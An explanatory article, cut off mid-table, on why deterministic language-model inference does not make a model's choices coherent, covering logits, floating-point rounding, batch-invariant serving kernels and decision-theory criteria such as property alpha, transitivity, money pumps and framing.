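# Why deterministic language-model inference does not guarantee coherent decisions

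## How a prompt becomes a choice

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People now let these programs make practical decisions, such as whether to grant a refund, which file to edit or where to put some savings. Engineers can run a model so that exactly the same input always produces exactly the same output, which they call deterministic inference. A model run this way can still make choices that are inconsistent with each other.

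Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between portfolios. In one example, Option A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% (a measure of how far returns tend to stray from the expected figure), and Option B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model has to reply with a single letter. If it replies "A", the safer portfolio, with all randomness switched off, it will give the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. But if the order is swapped so that the riskier portfolio becomes Option A, and the model still replies "A", it has switched to the riskier portfolio even though neither investment has changed.

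Swapping the order of two portfolios fairly often changes which one a model chooses. Seven of the twelve models have published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so Buchanan and Foster could inspect the scores behind each answer. They gave each of these models 180 pairs of prompts in which the portfolio with the higher return was also the riskier one. The two prompts in a pair differed only in which portfolio came first. In 14% of pairs, the model picked the same position both times and so chose a different portfolio. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemma 4 and 20% for the smaller of Alibaba's two Qwen 3 models. The figures in the paper's appendix contradict its main text, which states that models favour a position only when the two portfolios are identical, so that the choice doesn't affect the investment.

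Deterministic inference gives the same output whenever the prompt is the same, but one decision problem can be written as different prompts, and the model may choose differently for each. For example, it may allocate money differently when the same options are listed in a different order.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, gives the typical size of a vocabulary as tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model takes the whole sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the model ranks it as the next piece of text.

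Nothing in this calculation involves chance. It is a long series of multiplications, additions and similar operations, and with the same tokens, the same weights and the same arithmetic it yields the same logits. (On a shared server the arithmetic can shift slightly with whatever other requests the machine is processing, unless the server has a property called batch invariance.)

The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

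$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every probability comes out positive, and together they add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences matter. For a choice between "A" and "B" the quantity to watch is therefore the logit gap, the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Temperature divides the gap. A low temperature stretches small leads into large ones, and a high temperature flattens them.

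### From logits to an answer

One example is the portfolio question with Ministral 3, a small open model from Mistral AI. Buchanan and Foster fitted an equation that predicts Ministral 3's logit gap from the two returns, the two levels of risk and a constant for the model's bias toward the option listed first. When the safer portfolio is listed first, the equation predicts a gap of about 0.165 in favor of "A". This figure is a prediction, not a logged answer, but it is enough to show the steps.

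The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, so we can set the logit of "B" to 0 and that of "A" to 0.165. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are $e^{0.165} \approx 1.18$ for "A" and $e^0 = 1$ for "B". The probability of "A" is then 1.18 / 2.18, or about 0.54, and that of "B" is about 0.46. This calculation ignores other tokens, which have little effect because Ministral 3 puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the two letters.

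With the riskier portfolio listed first, the same equation again gives "A" the lead, by about 0.603, but "A" now refers to the riskier portfolio.

| Portfolio listed first, as "A" | Logit gap | Probability of "A" at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 | Token with the highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer (5% return) | 0.165 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | "A", the safer portfolio |
| Riskier (12% return) | 0.603 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 | "A", the riskier portfolio |

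The last step is to pick a token, and greedy decoding always picks the one with the highest logit. In the example, it returns "A" in both rows every time, even though "A" leads only slightly in the top row. A lead of 0.165 gives the same result as a lead of 16. If two tokens tie exactly, the software usually takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, so even ties come out the same way each time.

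In sampling, each option gets a range as wide as its probability. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose range contains it. In the top row at a temperature of 1, the range for "A" runs from 0 to 0.54 and "B" has the rest, so a draw of 0.30 yields "A" and a draw of 0.80 yields "B". Over many draws, the software will pick "A" about 54% of the time.

These draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled answer is therefore repeatable too, as long as the model, prompt, settings and arithmetic also stay the same. Deterministic inference thus includes both greedy decoding and sampling with a fixed seed.

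Temperature and seed are settings on the software that runs the model. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has a default temperature of 1.0 and no default seed, so it draws a new random sample for each request unless the user changes these settings. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the softmax formula, so vLLM uses greedy decoding instead.

Customers of commercial models often have less control. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Customers cannot choose greedy decoding for models like these, which is one reason the cleanest experiments on this subject tend to use models with published weights.

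### Reading an action from the text

A model produces only tokens. Other software has to read them and act on them, and this step leaves more room for judgement than one might expect.

Even a one-letter answer takes some interpretation, because vocabularies contain several versions of the same letter, with or without a leading space and in upper or lower case. For Ministral 3, Buchanan and Foster counted six different tokens as "A" and added up their probabilities. Models can also answer with something other than "A" or "B", and the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models from Meta put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens. An engineer can prevent this by restricting the output to a list of permitted tokens, which vLLM supports. The model then has to name one of the options, even when it would otherwise have begun an explanation or a refusal.

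Researchers can also let the model write freely and look for its answer in the text, instead of comparing the probabilities of the first token. The two methods sometimes give different answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models and option order, cites earlier work that compared them. Where they differed, the written answer was more stable when the researchers reordered the options. Part of a model's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from how its output is read, so a claim that a model "chose" something is incomplete without the method used to read its answer.

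Many recent models cannot make a choice in a single token, because they always write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's developer documentation lists GPT-6 Astra among the models whose reasoning the user cannot turn off. These models still compute logits and pick a token at each step, but their final choice depends on hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens that they generated themselves.

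Agents, systems that let a model act through other software, depend on the same kind of reading. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing a program's name and the details to pass to it. In a customer-support example from Hydari and Iqbal, one tool call looks up an order and another escalates the case to a human. The two calls differ by a few tokens but lead to different outcomes for the customer.

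### The same process, many times over

Models generate text one token at a time. The software adds each chosen token to the end of the text, and the model computes new logits from the extended text. If one token changes, the model computes the logits for every later token from a different text.

Agents add a larger loop around this one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model produces some reasoning and, say, a call to read a file. Codex runs the call, then adds the reasoning, the call and the contents of the file to the prompt and queries the model again. This goes on until the model writes a closing message to the user, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally contains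 the whole of the old one, word for word, with the latest steps at the end. (When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.)

An agent writes part of its own prompt, since the text from which it computes step four includes what it did at step three. Deterministic inference guarantees that two runs will match only as long as their prompts match, and a prompt also contains whatever the tools returned. If a database changes between two runs, the agent may act differently in the second. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise readers to interpret "temperature zero" narrowly, as meaning that the software has stopped sampling. Readers can infer little from it about what a deployed agent will do next.

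### Prompts and decision problems

A prompt is the exact text that the model receives, including instructions and earlier turns. A decision problem is the set of options and their consequences. Many prompts can describe one decision problem. Buchanan and Foster wrote their portfolio question in three versions (conversational, compact and neutrally worded), and each can list the portfolios in either order. All six resulting prompts describe the same choice between two investments, but they are different inputs, and the model computes separate logits for each.

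The presentation of a decision problem is the way a prompt describes it, including the wording, the order and labels of the options, and the frame. A frame is one of several ways to describe the same consequences, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. In the portfolio question, the first option is always labeled "A", so swapping the investments changes both the position and the label of each. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) includes a stock-picking question in which position can change without the label, because the moderate-risk Company A and the high-risk Company B keep their names when their order changes.

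A reversal occurs when a model chooses different options in two presentations of the same decision problem. The two versions of the portfolio question swap the options' letters, so a model that answers "A" to both has reversed its choice, and a model that switches from "A" to "B" has not. Different answers to an identical prompt are ordinary variation between runs, which deterministic inference removes, and they do not count as reversals.

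Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve money and in choices where the model strongly favors one option. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when the researchers shuffled a list of 20 possible categories for a piece of text. They also had the model judge each category alone, to measure its certainty independently of order. More than a third of answers changed when the top category's probability in these separate judgments was below 0.8, and 7% still changed when it was 0.999 or higher.

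The way a task is presented can change by accident. Bolin mentions that an early version of Codex's support for outside tools had a bug and did not always list the tools in the same order. Bolin's concern is wasted computing time, because the system can reuse earlier work only when the beginning of the prompt is identical. But the bug also meant that an agent with the same tools and task could receive a different prompt, and deterministic inference does not guarantee the same output for different prompts.

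## What makes inference deterministic

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some of the eight tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, and it did not write the same text all ten times for any question.

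Later papers often quote a larger figure from this study, a gap of up to 70%. Atil and colleagues calculated this gap, which is larger than the difference between any two runs, by comparing the total for the best of the ten answers to each question with the total for the worst.

Newer commercial models also give varying outputs. In *The Great Pretender*, a 2026 study of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), researchers sent each test prompt ten times at temperature zero. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but 58.5% of the time for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

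Temperature zero removes the random draw at the end of the calculation, so this variation must come from the logits. The smallest model Atil and colleagues tested gave the same output every time when they ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, which is a clue to the cause.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

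$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with the 21-digit number that rounding removes it. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. He also added eight numbers whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

Language models usually run in bfloat16, a less precise format than the one in these examples. It stores 1.00012 as exactly 1, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Every logit results from a long chain of sums, and each sum can be rounded up or down.

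If a computer always adds the same numbers in the same order, it makes the same rounding errors and gets the same total. Rounding therefore makes a program unpredictable only if something changes the order.

### How other people's requests change the order

Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. The small programs that run on GPUs are called kernels. A server usually processes requests in batches because this is much more efficient, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment.

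Kernels split up their work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. If there is only one request, giving the whole row to one core would leave the others idle, so the kernel has one core compute *a* + *b* and another compute *c* + *d*, then adds the two results. If there are four requests, there is enough work for every core, so each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right.

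Suppose the arithmetic keeps three significant digits and the row is 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Added from left to right, the row totals 100, because 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100 each time. If the row is split in two, the first half rounds to 100 and the second half is 0.8, so the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. The request is the same in both cases, and only the number of other requests differs.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels that compute a language model's output generally don't add up results in the order that cores finish. Many engineers had blamed that kind of addition for varying outputs, because cores finish in an unpredictable order, which would change the total from run to run. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The server as a whole is also deterministic, in that the same set of requests always produces the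 same set of outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests, so from the user's side the output seems to vary at random.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so most rounding errors don't change the text. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model was choosing between "know" and "have". On one hardware setup, "know" was more probable, by 49.75% to 43.91%. On another, "have" was, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding had moved the gap between their logits by about 0.125. In the portfolio example, the safer portfolio led by 0.165, so rounding on this scale could flip a choice that was only slightly closer.

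A single changed token can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched at all.

Models that write out long reasoning are especially sensitive to rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation across setups was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both standard deviations fell to zero with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16. A little variation remained on other tests because greater precision reduces rounding errors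 but doesn't eliminate them.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

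The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Three kinds of operation needed new kernels, because they are the ones that add up many numbers:

- Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, and to do this it needs the sum of their squares. The new kernel keeps each of these sums on a single core at every batch size, even if other cores then have nothing to do.
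- Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work. Standard kernels split its sums between cores when the batch is small, or switch to a chip instruction that adds in a different order. The new kernel uses one configuration for all sizes, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.
- Attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three. Its sums run over the whole text so far, so with a long text the kernel has to split them to be fast enough. Standard kernels decide how many pieces they need and divide the text evenly, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The new kernel fixes the size of a piece instead. With a size of 256, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

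The attention kernel also has to treat a text the same way whether the server processes it all at once or in parts. In a separate speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the deterministic version took 42 seconds.

### A formal definition

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, give a formula for what this achieves. They write a model's output *y* as

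$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The prompt | Listing the riskier portfolio first |
| *s* | The seed used for sampling | Choosing another seed |
| *M* | The model's code and weights | An update to the model |
| *D* | The deployment: the serving software and its version, the type of GPU, and how the work is divided between GPUs | Moving to newer GPUs |
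| *T* | The "commitment tuple", a set of kernel settings that the operator fixes in advance (not the temperature) | Retuning the server for different traffic |
| *B* | The batch state: the other requests, this request's place among them, and how much of its prompt the server has already processed and stored | A busier server |

A request is batch-invariant if

$$F(x, s; M, D, T; B) = F(x, s; M, D, T; B')$$

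for every pair of batch states *B* and *B′*. Temperature and the other sampling settings have to stay the same as well, a condition that Zhao and colleagues spell out in a similar definition.

Both sides of the equation have the same prompt *x* and seed *s*. If *x* lists the safer portfolio first and *x′* lists the riskier one first, batch invariance fixes the output for each prompt but does not constrain how the two outputs relate to each other.

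Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, use a stricter definition, which requires the logits to match bit for bit, not just the tokens. They also note that determinism implies little about quality, since a program that ignored its input and always returned logits of zero would be deterministic.

Xin and colleagues tested how much the batch state matters by giving two models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They used greedy decoding and changed only the load on the server, sending 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all of them at once. With standard settings, the smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced text that changed with the load on 790 problems and a final answer that changed on 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. The smaller model's overall score stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so someone who looked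 only at the score would have missed the changes.

### What determinism costs

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, now each have an optional deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* introduced SGLang's mode in September 2025, less than two weeks after the Thinking Machines essay. The mode made the server about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. At first it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it worked on at most two GPUs. By November 2026 it passed Xin and colleagues' tests on a mixture-of-experts model spread over four GPUs.

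Much of the demand for deterministic inference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The software that writes the answers and the software that trains on them often compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can ruin the training. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, a small model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software but rose to 0.843 with matching arithmetic. This problem is unrelated to whether a model's choices are consistent across different prompts.

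The deterministic modes are slow because they use the same conservative kernel for each operation, regardless of batch size. This slows every request in the batch, including those that don't need determinism. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, it processed 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the speed for the whole batch fell to 415 tokens per second.

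In 2026, researchers found several ways to reduce the slowdown from deterministic inference. Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which lets the server generate tokens the fast way and then checks them in fixed-size blocks, so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If a token fails the check, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction. Users can turn on determinism for individual requests. In the test with 11 requests, the system generated 911 tokens per second.

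CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast standard kernels and holds the batch size constant. Most of these kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun processes each new prompt alone, then generates text in batches padded with dummy tokens to a fixed size, such as 256. It processed 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. This works well on a busy server, but with a single user nearly all of the work goes into dummy tokens, and CoRun can be slower than vLLM's deterministic mode.

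Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the server chooses between them, and sets their options, according to the batch. Detent, the system from Xin and colleagues, finds the few values that these choices depend on (six for Llama 3.1 70B) and fixes them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

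The highest of those figures are a little unfair to the older modes, because some came from tests in which requests arrived faster than the server could answer them. When Xin and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons at loads each system could sustain, the older modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the kind of traffic it handles. In the worst case, it took about four times as long on long documents when tuned for short chats as when tuned for those documents.

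### Where deterministic modes still fail

A deterministic mode may work for one model and fail for another. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues compared logits from vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its use of cached computation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the logits from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic setups had mismatches in every category of comparison. When only the batch varied, their logits matched in 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons.

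Some of these mismatches arose because Gemma limits part of its attention to nearby tokens. One of the attention kernels uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to apply that limit, and this affects how it splits up its sums. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the text, since the same token may still have the highest logit, but it means the mode can't guarantee the same output.

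Qin and colleagues built a system called Vosti and wrote a computer-checked proof that its scheduling and main kernels are deterministic. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, such as the compiler that translates the kernels for the GPU. Vosti runs on only one GPU. It generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but is slower overall than SGLang's.

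Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode could produce different outputs from the same seed, depending on how other requests in the batch were sampled. The mode derives the randomness for each request from that request's seed, so other requests should not affect it. But the output changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or a different sampling method. It stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

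The number of GPUs can also affect the output. Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so operators divide each layer between several, and the server adds up their partial results. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the numbers are grouped for addition, which can change the total even if each kernel is batch-invariant. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B with 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, using fixed seeds. Standard software gave 12 different outputs per problem on a mathematics test, and batch-invariant kernels still gave about eight. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to one by adding the numbers in a tree of pairs that stays the same for any number of GPUs. Their method made the server 22% to 63% slower.

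### What remains unfixed

All of these guarantees hold for one fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both exclude changes in hardware, number format and software version, any of which can alter the arithmetic. Retuning a server can also alter it. Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for the lightest load and the heavier ones, so its text on the mathematics problems could differ between them. If a company updates a model, the new weights may give a different answer to the same prompt, even if inference is deterministic.

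Commercial services have given their customers weaker assurances of determinism. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that, at the time, Google described its outputs as mostly deterministic, OpenAI recommended setting a seed to reduce variation further, and Anthropic suggested sampling several times and comparing the results. A seed fixes the random draws, but it can't prevent rounding differences in the logits. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are server settings, so customers benefit from them only if the provider turns them on. Some commercial models don't let customers choose greedy decoding.

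If a hosted model changes its answer when the options change places, the cause may be the new order or a busier server. Researchers testing for reversals need to send each version several times to tell which. If they run the model themselves, in a deterministic mode that supports that model, one answer to each version is enough.

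## What coherent choice requires

Deterministic inference makes a model respond the same way each time it gets the same prompt, but coherence requires its choices to be consistent across different decision problems and across different presentations of the same problem. Economists and psychologists developed the standard requirements for people decades before language models existed. Most of these requirements can be checked from a record of choices alone.

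### Choice functions

A choice function is a rule that assigns to each set of options exactly one option from that set. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, write $X$ for all the options a person might ever face, $A$ for the ones she faces now, and $c(A)$ for the one she picks. The rule has to cover every possible $A$. A job applicant's choice function specifies the job she would take if every job in the world were open to her, and the job she would take from any shorter list of offers.

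Suppose there are three places to put some savings: cash, bonds and stocks. The three pairs and the full set each offer a choice. With two possible picks from each pair and three from the full set, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions, and each of them always makes the same pick from a given set. Osborne and Rubinstein call a choice function rationalizable if a single ranking of the options puts the chosen one highest in every set. Only six of the 24 are rationalizable, one for each way to rank three things. With four options there are 20,736 choice functions and only 24 rankings, so a choice function picked at random has a 1 in 864 chance of fitting one.

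The ranking itself can be arbitrarily strange. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. Her choices are rational in the technical sense, which requires only that a person's choices not conflict with one another.

### Independence from irrelevant options

If someone picks bonds when cash, bonds and stocks are all available, she should still pick bonds when stocks are gone. In general, for any two sets $A$ and $B$,

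$$\text{if } B \subset A \text{ and } c(A) \in B, \text{ then } c(B) = c(A).$$

Economists call this property α. Border notes that the mathematician John Nash used it earlier in his theory of bargaining under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

When the number of options is finite, property α is enough to guarantee a ranking that matches every choice. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by building the ranking. The person chooses from all the options, and her pick ranks first. She then chooses from the remaining options, and that pick ranks second, and so on until none are left. For any set $A$, she chose its highest-ranked member from a set containing that option and everything ranked below it. Since that set contains all of $A$, property α implies that she also picks this option from $A$.

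In the classic violation, from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon for $2.50 rather than steak for $4.00. The waiter then tells him that snails and frog's legs are also available. He detests both, but he changes his order to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits both orders, because his choice between salmon and steak reversed when the other two dishes were added.

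His behavior is sensible, though, because a kitchen that serves snails probably knows how to cook a steak. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore treat good steak and doubtful steak as two different options, which removes the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry has a similar case, in which a polite guest takes an apple if there is also an orange in the bowl but won't take the last piece of fruit. Redefining options this way needs limits, because if we can split them as finely as we like, no pattern of choices will count as inconsistent.

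Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which people's choices are harder to justify. About 1,300 people chose between two cameras, and about the same number chose from those two and a third.

| Camera | Average rating | Megapixels | Share choosing it from two | Share choosing it from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 6 | 48% | 30% |
| B | 8.3 | 9 | 52% | 68% |
| C | 8.1 | 7 | not offered | 2% |

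Camera C is worse than B in both respects, and hardly anyone wanted it. But its presence made B look better, and B's share rose by 16 percentage points. People probably couldn't have learned anything about A or B from the existence of C.

### The weak axiom of revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a consistency test for shoppers that uses only their purchases. For choice functions, his weak axiom of revealed preference requires that someone who chooses $x$ from a set that also contains $y$ never chooses $y$ from a set that also contains $x$.

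Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs $2 a cup and tea costs $1, and she buys four coffees and two teas. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two coffees and four teas. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she could have afforded it but didn't buy it. She has chosen each basket over the other, which violates the weak axiom.

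Property α compares a set with one of its subsets, while the weak axiom compares any two overlapping sets. The two conditions are equivalent for a choice function that covers every set. Suppose someone picks $x$ from $A$ and $y$ from $B$, and both options are in both sets. Property α requires her to pick $x$ from the overlap of $A$ and $B$, because she picked it from $A$, and to pick $y$ from the overlap, because she picked it from $B$. So $x$ and $y$ must be the same option.

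The weak axiom can hold despite a conflict when the record of choices is incomplete. Suppose someone chooses cash over bonds, bonds over stocks, and stocks over cash. She has never contradicted herself about any one pair, so she satisfies the weak axiom, but no ranking fits her choices because they form a cycle. Whichever one she then picks from all three, she will violate the axiom. If she picks cash, for example, she passes up stocks, which she earlier chose over cash. Border shows more generally that if the record covers all pairs and triples, the weak axiom holds exactly when a complete ranking, with ties allowed, fits the choices. Anyone who tests only pairs has to check for cycles separately.

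### Transitivity

Transitivity rules out these circles. If someone prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, she must also prefer $x$ to $z$.

A person can break this rule with a decent reason for every step. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) tells the story of an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

- Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
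- Contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

She prefers A to B because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays enough more than A to outweigh the difference in prestige, so she prefers C to A.

Transitivity is controversial. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), point out that it is likely to hold when people judge each option separately, but not when the value of an option depends on what they compare it with. Someone who wants to avoid regret may value a job differently depending on which other job she had to give up. The philosopher Donald Davidson took the opposite view, and compared preference to length. If A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, it would be unclear what we were measuring, and he thought the same of "preferred to".

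### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that someone with circular preferences will pay to end up where she started. In Gustafsson's story, the academic holds contract A, and the dean offers to change it for a small bribe. She prefers each new contract to the one she has, so she pays $20 each time.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full professor) | C (assistant professor) | $20 |
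| 2 | C (assistant professor) | B (associate professor) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate professor) | A (full professor) | $60 |

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Osborne and Rubinstein show that the same trick works on anyone who violates property α. Suppose a customer picks camera A when the choice is between A and B, but picks B when camera C is also available. She owns B. A dealer offers to swap it for A for $1, and she accepts. For another $1, he then offers to swap A for either B or C. With all three available, she takes B, so she has spent $2 and owns the camera she started with.

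According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the money-pump argument assumes that the options can be combined with money and that, however much the agent has already paid, she would still pay some further amount for the next swap.

The main reply is that the academic could look ahead. If the dean knows what offers are coming and she doesn't, her loss may only show that he is better informed. Suppose instead that she knows about all three trades in advance and works backward from the last one. At the third trade, she would swap B for A. So if she accepts the second trade, she will end up with A and have paid $60. If she refuses it, she keeps C and has paid $20, which she prefers, so she will refuse. The first trade then amounts to paying $20 to get C instead of A. She accepts it because she prefers C, and the pump stops after one payment.

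This reply defeats the standard pump but not every pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to build one that works on people who look ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version called the Upfront Money Pump, which we can run with the dean's contracts. She holds A, and the dean tells her about three offers:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A, and the meeting ends.
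2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and the meeting ends.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for C at no charge.

Working backward, she sees that she would take C at the third offer. She would therefore accept B at the second offer, because she prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B, and she prefers A even after paying $20. Looking ahead therefore leads her to pay $20 to keep a contract that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

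She could still escape if she could plan to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, even though she would prefer C at the third offer. Gustafsson rejects this solution, but it deserves serious consideration because it gives up only the assumption that each choice should depend solely on what can still happen. Osborne and Rubinstein note that the whole argument depends on the victim not noticing what is happening, and they leave readers to judge whether it is persuasive.

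### Description invariance

Description invariance requires the choice to depend on the decision problem, not on how it is presented. It concerns a single set of options described in different ways, whereas the requirements so far concern different sets. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this extensionality, a term from logic, and in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981) described it as so elementary that we hardly notice it. In his example, a shopper's income and all prices double on the same day. She can afford the same baskets as before, so economists confidently predict that she will buy the same one, even though every number in the description of her situation has changed.

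The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this requirement invariance. In their 1986 paper, they ordered the principles behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to reject. Many theorists had already given up the principle that people should ignore outcomes that are the same whatever they choose. Transitivity could be questioned, but invariance and dominance (the rule against taking an option that is worse in some respect and better in none) seemed essential. Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that theorists rarely state invariance as an assumption, because it is already built into the notation. Real choosers can violate description invariance, but a choice function can't, because $c(A)$ depends only on the set of options, not on how someone described it.

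The standard demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as lives lost.

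| Group | The certain program | The gamble | Chose the certain program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 72% | 28% |
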